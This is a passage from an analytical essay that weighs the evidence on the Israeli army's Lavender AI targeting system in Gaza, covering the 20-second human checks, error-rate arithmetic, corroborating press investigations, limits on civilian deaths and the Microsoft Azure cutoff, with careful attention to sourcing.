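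In the army's version, a person who already suspects someone consults the database, while in the officers' version, the software first produces a list of names and a person then confirms them. The term "decision support" fits both accounts, so it can't settle which is true. If officers did start from a list, the software determined which of Gaza's residents came under suspicion, even if it never ordered a strike.

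Schmitt acknowledges that he has no first-hand knowledge of how the army uses Lavender. He relies on media reports, explanations of the systems, his own experience and discussions with targeting experts. He also says that Lavender has no "predictive" function, meaning that it does not anticipate who might join an armed group. The officers said that it estimated who already belonged to one, so he does not answer their claim.

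He is more persuasive when he argues that the 20-second check is one step in a longer process and that critics have taken it out of context. He says that judging the check requires knowing how Lavender produces its output and what happens afterwards. The army has not published the operating procedure, which would help to explain this.

Schmitt also argues that soldiers often trust their own instincts over a machine, and that commanders are especially unlikely to defer to one. This may be true of armies in general, but B. told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier. Schmitt himself calls reports of officers accepting whatever the systems generate "especially troubling".

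Sylvia was sceptical at first but partly changed his mind. In his early article on the Gospel, he thought it unlikely that even the Israeli army would use such an advanced and autonomous system. He argued that it would have to combine many kinds of data, weigh their reliability and produce a usable target, and that commanders would not readily trust it. These reasons apply less strongly to Lavender, because scoring people by their resemblance to a known group is a much simpler task.

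In mid-2024, he wrote in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that the Lavender reporting had "challenged many assumptions". He said the facts remained contentious, but that the sheer number of targets made it more likely that people were not thoroughly analysing each one. His change of mind came largely from Abraham's report, so it does not independently corroborate that report. The number of targets is separate evidence, but a large staff working from a list prepared before the war could also account for it.

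### How a human check can become empty

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Klonowska cites the legal scholar Marta Bo, who warns that it leads people to rely too much on such systems in complex decisions. Tal Mimran, who defends the army's procedures, answers that a commander can always disregard a recommendation, but he has also said that people are more likely to accept one under pressure. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that machine-learning systems are often opaque, which makes their mistakes hard to detect.

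A human check is useful only if the reviewer has information that could prove the machine wrong, time to look at it and permission to reject the target. If an officer confirms only that a target is male, the army can truthfully say that a person approved the target, but the officer has not checked whether the man is a militant. Schmitt believes that analysts can open the raw intelligence behind a suggestion from the Gospel. Even if this was also possible with Lavender, it would have helped only when officers looked at the intelligence.

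Lack of time does not fully explain the short checks. The officer who described them told The Guardian, in a passage that UPI quotes, that he did "dozens of them every day". At 20 seconds each, 50 checks would have taken him about 17 minutes. At two minutes each, they would have taken less than two hours, though he may have had a great deal of other work.

Automation bias is only part of the explanation. Sylvia also mentions fatigue and pressure to approve large numbers of targets. If the army told officers they didn't need to examine the underlying intelligence, as Abraham's sources say, an officer who skipped it was following a policy. Commanders would have chosen that policy, though they may have done so because they trusted the software too much.

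### 3,700 names and 206 hours

Some simple arithmetic shows the scale of what the officers described, and how easily the figures can mislead. Suppose that Lavender marked 37,000 people and that 90 percent of them were militants:

*37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700 wrong names*

If an officer spent 20 seconds on each name, the whole list would take:

*37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours*

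Ten officers sharing the work could have finished in about 21 hours each, or less than three working days.

Neither result is a count of people killed. The army may never have attacked many of the 3,700, and a strike on a correctly marked man could kill a dozen relatives who were never on the list. The 206 hours cover only one quick check of each marked person, not the later examination of collateral damage.

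The figure of 3,700 also depends on the sample of several hundred names. If the army checked 300 and found 30 mistakes, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 7 to 14 percent by chance alone, or roughly 2,600 to 5,200 people. This range assumes that the checkers made no mistakes and that the error rate stayed the same as the list changed.

The definition of "militant" could matter even more. If 90 of every 100 people in the sample had some link to Hamas, but ten of those 90 were police officers or civil servants, 20 in every 100 would be outside the armed wings. The number of wrong names would then double to 7,400.

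The size of the armed groups offers a rough test of which definition the checkers used. If 90 percent of the list belonged to the armed wings, Lavender had found 33,300 members. That would be most of the two groups' fighters by Schmitt's estimate, which puts Hamas's military wing at 30,000 to 40,000 people and Islamic Jihad at a few thousand more. On The Guardian's lower estimate of 25,000 to 30,000 for Hamas, it would be nearly everyone in both groups, or more people than they had. Either would be remarkable, because according to B., Israel had not routinely tracked the junior ranks. It seems more likely that the 90 percent included people with looser ties to Hamas, although the estimates are too rough to prove it.

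### Machines, commanders and the death toll

Some critics of the war also dislike the emphasis on AI because they think it takes too much of the blame off commanders. Alex writes that "the technology is not the issue" and that armies can point to such a tool to justify killing whole families. +972 itself published a similar argument three weeks after the Lavender report, in Goodfriend (2024), *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*. Sylvia concludes that people should blame any failures of accuracy "solely on human choices".

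The army and its harshest critics agree that people made the decisions. The army says this to show that it kept control of the process, but if the officers described the checks accurately, it also means that commanders are responsible for those checks.

The software did make a difference. Klonowska warns against treating these systems as mere replacements for human analysts, since speed and volume can change how an army fights. She also points to engineers, whom most commentators overlook. Someone had to choose whose data to label "Hamas operative" and decide that 90 percent was good enough. According to the officers, commanders decided to attack junior militants at home, and Lavender gave them far more names than analysts could have found by hand in the time. The policy would have been hard to carry out on that scale by hand, though commanders could have used the software without adopting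 it.

To work out how many deaths Lavender contributed to, an investigator would need to know which strikes began with a name it generated and how many people each strike killed, and to estimate which of the houses hit the army would have bombed anyway. As Sylvia (2025) notes, the army has yet to let outsiders examine its systems, and the six officers Abraham interviewed could not supply these figures either.

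## What later reporting and documents confirmed or complicated

Other journalists have since interviewed Israeli officers about the same targeting process, and some have obtained military or company records. Their work corroborates Abraham's reporting only where it draws on evidence beyond his six witnesses. Much of what people now write about Lavender does not corroborate his April 2024 report because it derives from that report.

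### Papers that repeat the report

The 90 percent accuracy figure comes from the officers' recollection of a check on several hundred names. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of AI and authoritarian practices, restates it as "a 10% identification error margin", as if it were a measured property of the system. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) describes a UN Special Rapporteur as "confirming" in June 2025 that the army had developed Lavender and two related systems to generate lists of targets. The quoted passage mentions no witness or document, so it lends the claim the official's authority without adding evidence.

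Other writers are more open about their sources. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) states in a footnote that information on Lavender comes mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. A Lieber Institute post on facial recognition in Gaza begins its account with "According to media reports".

Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist at Germany's Weizenbaum Institute, and the international lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock wrote a paper on the system, *Automating civilian harm*, for a computing conference in June 2026. Rehak presented its argument in a talk the month before. Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz's *Bericht* (2026), a German privacy association's record of the talk, lists his sources as publications, interviews with whistleblowers and internal documents, but does not identify who conducted the interviews. Its main details of how officers used Lavender, including the 20-second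 check, the lowered thresholds and the cheaper bombs for junior targets, were already in Abraham's report. Rehak and Woodcock compare these practices with the laws of war. Their legal analysis may be sound if the facts are right, but it is not evidence for those facts.

The association's summary also changes a fact by saying that the system allows fewer civilian deaths for people with lower scores. The officers Abraham interviewed said the limit on civilian deaths depended on the target's rank. The score measured how likely he was to be a militant at all, so a very junior fighter could have a very high score.

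The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) tried to link the software to particular victims and concluded that many civilians "have apparently been killed by the system". The qualifier is needed because relatives can establish who died in a house but would need the army's target file to know whether Lavender had produced the target's name.

### What other witnesses said about Lavender

Three investigations have their own sources. The New York Times published *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley et al., 2024), about the army's bombing rules. Three days later, The Washington Post published *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), about the history of the army's AI tools. The Associated Press (AP) followed in February 2025 with a report on the army's use of American commercial AI.

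| | Kingsley, New York Times | The Washington Post | Associated Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| People interviewed | Over 100 soldiers and officials, more than 25 of whom had helped vet, approve or strike targets | More than a dozen people familiar with the systems | Six current or former soldiers and 14 technology workers |
| Documents | Dozens of military records | Some, not described in detail | Internal company data and documents |
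| What Lavender is | A database of suspected militants (16 sources) | A program that scores people (three sources) | A program that ranks people from 0 to 100 (one officer) |

The Post and AP reports support what Abraham's witnesses said about scoring. The Post's three sources said that Lavender estimates how likely each person is to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said a score could rise if someone shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed address or phone number, or appeared in Hamas files. AP's officer, who had used the army's systems, mentioned family ties and intercepted calls. Abraham had taken his own examples from the Unit 8200 commander's book, which does not name Lavender, so these accounts add support that his examples lacked. However, some of the Post's examples closely match those Abraham had already published, so a source could have repeated them from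 his article.

The New York Times gives an account closer to the army's. The 16 soldiers and officials it cites said that Lavender was one of several databases listing the phone numbers and home addresses of suspected militants. Even if all six of Abraham's officers were among them, at least ten were new witnesses. The newspaper does not mention scores. A database can store a score, so the omission does not disprove the scoring, but it shows that many people who knew the system could describe it without making the score its main feature.

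In April 2024 the army denied having any system that tries to predict who is a militant. The Post and AP witnesses still make that denial harder to believe, but they add less support if any of them had already spoken to Abraham, and readers cannot find out whether they had.

Later reporting partly confirms Abraham's account and also narrows it. At least eight officers told The New York Times that the amount of verification varied from unit to unit. Some said they would confirm a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three said that in other units, being listed in Lavender was enough. The army denied that this was policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

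Two of the Post's sources said that the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction, but reduced this to one at the start of the war. An intelligence officer said that some poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating the prediction at all. Another person said that at certain times the only check was whether the target was male. This source said that "they cut the work in half - which is okay, because it's war", but objected that soldiers sometimes cut all of it.

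These accounts make it likely that some units did little or no checking, though a few of the witnesses may also be Abraham's sources. They do not show that this went on for "many, many months", as Abraham later said. The Post also reports that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. Even the shortest time is nine times the 20 seconds that one of Abraham's officers described, so that officer's experience was probably at the extreme end.

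Schmitt and other defenders of the army's process argue that later stages of review would catch an analyst's mistakes. However, according to the Post, an analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but the reports that reached senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. One former senior official doubted that even the person preparing the report knew. A commander could still question the target, but would not know that an algorithm had produced the finding.

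AP's examples show how bad data could put civilians under suspicion. One officer found that the only incriminating evidence in several people's profiles was a spreadsheet titled "finals", which listed at least 1,000 high school students due to sit an exam. He also saw a machine translation confuse the Arabic word for "payment" with the identical word for the grip of a grenade launcher. He caught both mistakes, the second only because he happened to be there. AP does not say that either involved Lavender.

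None of the three investigations independently reports the list of 37,000 people, the 90 percent accuracy figure or the 20-second check. These figures still depend on the officers who spoke to Abraham.

### How many civilians an officer could risk

Later reporting confirms Abraham's account of permitted civilian deaths much more firmly. In 2024, A. said that the army allowed 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and B. said the limit was 15 in the first week. Kingsley and his colleagues found an order that matches the higher figure. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, the military leadership authorized mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. The reporters verified the orders they describe with officers who knew the contents.

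The army had four levels of risk, which allowed zero, up to five, up to ten or up to 20 civilian deaths. The order made the highest level standard. On 5 November, the leadership began to require special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no immediate threat to Israeli troops. By late January 2024, that requirement covered nearly all strikes except those on the most senior Hamas commanders.

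B.'s figures fit these orders less well. He remembered a limit of 15 that fell to five and later rose again. His own unit may have had a stricter limit, or he may have misremembered. The Post also gives a figure of about 15, from testimonies that the Israeli organisation Breaking the Silence collected from soldiers, so others may have remembered that number too.

According to the officers, the army approved sweeping use of Lavender's list about two weeks into the war. The limit of 20 was already in force, and it also covered strikes on targets such as small ammunition stores and tunnel entrances. Lavender therefore can't have caused the army to adopt the limit, although it may have given officers many more targets to apply it to.

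In its October 2026 reply to *NAZA*, which Ben Kimon quotes, the army said that binding directives had "never granted automatic authorization" for strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk. It gave 20 deaths for a junior operative as an example. This does not contradict The New York Times, because an order can allow an officer to risk up to 20 civilians and still require him to decide each time whether the target justifies the harm. The army did not deny that the limit existed. When The Times sent the army a summary of its findings in 2024, the army acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October.

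The dispute is about whether officers made that separate judgment. A source in Abraham's November 2023 report described "Collateral Damage 5" as very close to automatic approval for any target within the limit. The Times also reported that a dozen officers recalled some colleagues becoming less strict about military protocol after the Hamas attack. The army could settle what the rule required by publishing the order of 7 October, but the order would not show how carefully officers applied it.

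Four officers involved in target selection told The Times that generals or politicians had occasionally approved strikes on senior commanders that endangered more than 100 civilians. Three of them named the late October 2023 strike on Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. The monitoring group Airwars estimated that this strike killed at least 125 other people. Abraham's claim about such approvals therefore no longer depends only on his own sources.

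The Times also reported that an order of 8 October allowed strikes across Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. The army removed this limit two days later. The man in *NAZA* who spoke of "approval for 500" might have been recalling the daily limit, but Ynet describes him as talking about a single building. The order does not support a claim that the army approved 500 deaths in one strike.

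Any limit on civilian deaths depends on an estimate of how many people are in the building. Seventeen soldiers and officials described to The Times the same estimation method as the officers Abraham interviewed. The method reduces a building's pre-war population by the share of the neighbourhood that has left, which the army estimated from phone signals in each of 620 sectors.

On 16 November 2023, this method would have produced a very wrong number for the Malaka family's house in Zeitoun, a largely empty part of Gaza City. Sixteen people lived there before the war. If, say, 80 percent of the area's residents had left, the estimate would have been:

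*16 × (1 − 0.80) = 3.2 people*

Two surviving brothers said that 52 people were in the house and that at least 42 died. The army told The Times that it was trying to destroy a tunnel, so the case is evidence about the estimates, not about Lavender.

### The 83 percent figure

In August 2025, Abraham and his colleagues published figures from a classified army database of dead militants, in +972 Magazine as *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* and in The Guardian as *Revealed* (Graham-Harrison and Abraham, 2025). Abraham worked on the story himself, so it is not outside confirmation of his reporting, but it relies on the army's own figures and not only on officers' memories.

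By May 2025, the database listed 7,330 militants as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, or 8,900 together. Gaza's health ministry had then counted about 53,000 deaths. The journalists treated everyone else as a civilian:

*(53,000 − 8,900) ÷ 53,000 ≈ 83%*

Counting only the certain deaths gives 86 percent.

The words "at least" in the headline are too strong, because the figure is an estimate that could be too high or too low. The journalists' sources said the true number of dead militants was probably higher than the database showed, because it left out militants the army could not identify by name and people who fought without being members. But the health ministry may have missed many deaths, which could raise the civilian share. Even so, the estimate is far from the army's public claims. For the army's earlier ratio of two civilians to one militant to be right, about 17,700 of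 the 53,000 dead would have to be militants, roughly twice the number in the database.

The army confirmed that the database existed, and its first reply to +972 Magazine did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later, after The Guardian asked about the same data, the army said the figures were "incorrect" and did not reflect the data in its systems. It gave no corrected number, so the objection is hard to assess.

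The article does not mention Lavender, and its figures cover ground fighting as well as air strikes over 19 months. The civilian share cannot show how accurate the software was, because a strike on a correctly identified militant could also kill his whole family.

The database weakens one argument against the 90 percent accuracy figure. If the figure meant that 90 percent of the people Lavender marked belonged to the armed wings, the system had correctly marked 33,300 members, which seemed implausibly close to some outside estimates of total membership. But the army's database lists 47,653 people as active members, and 33,300 is about 70 percent of that. The comparison is rough, because the database dates from 2025 and draws on captured documents that the journalists could not verify.

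It also shows why reading the 37,000 marked people as a death toll would be a mistake. Even if Lavender had marked all 8,900 militants in the database, they would make up less than a quarter of its list.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press in February 2025 that the army used Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to compile material from mass surveillance, including phone calls and texts. That August, Abraham and colleagues at The Guardian, citing unnamed sources and leaked company documents, reported that Unit 8200 kept a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft then reviewed its own business records, and in September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had cut off a unit of Israel's defence ministry from some storage and AI services.

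Microsoft had its own records and little commercial reason to side with the journalists against an important customer, so its decision is a good reason to trust Abraham's handling of unnamed sources, at least where he also had documents. He published no documents about Lavender's use in the war, and Microsoft's records of the services it sold could not show how officers approved a strike.
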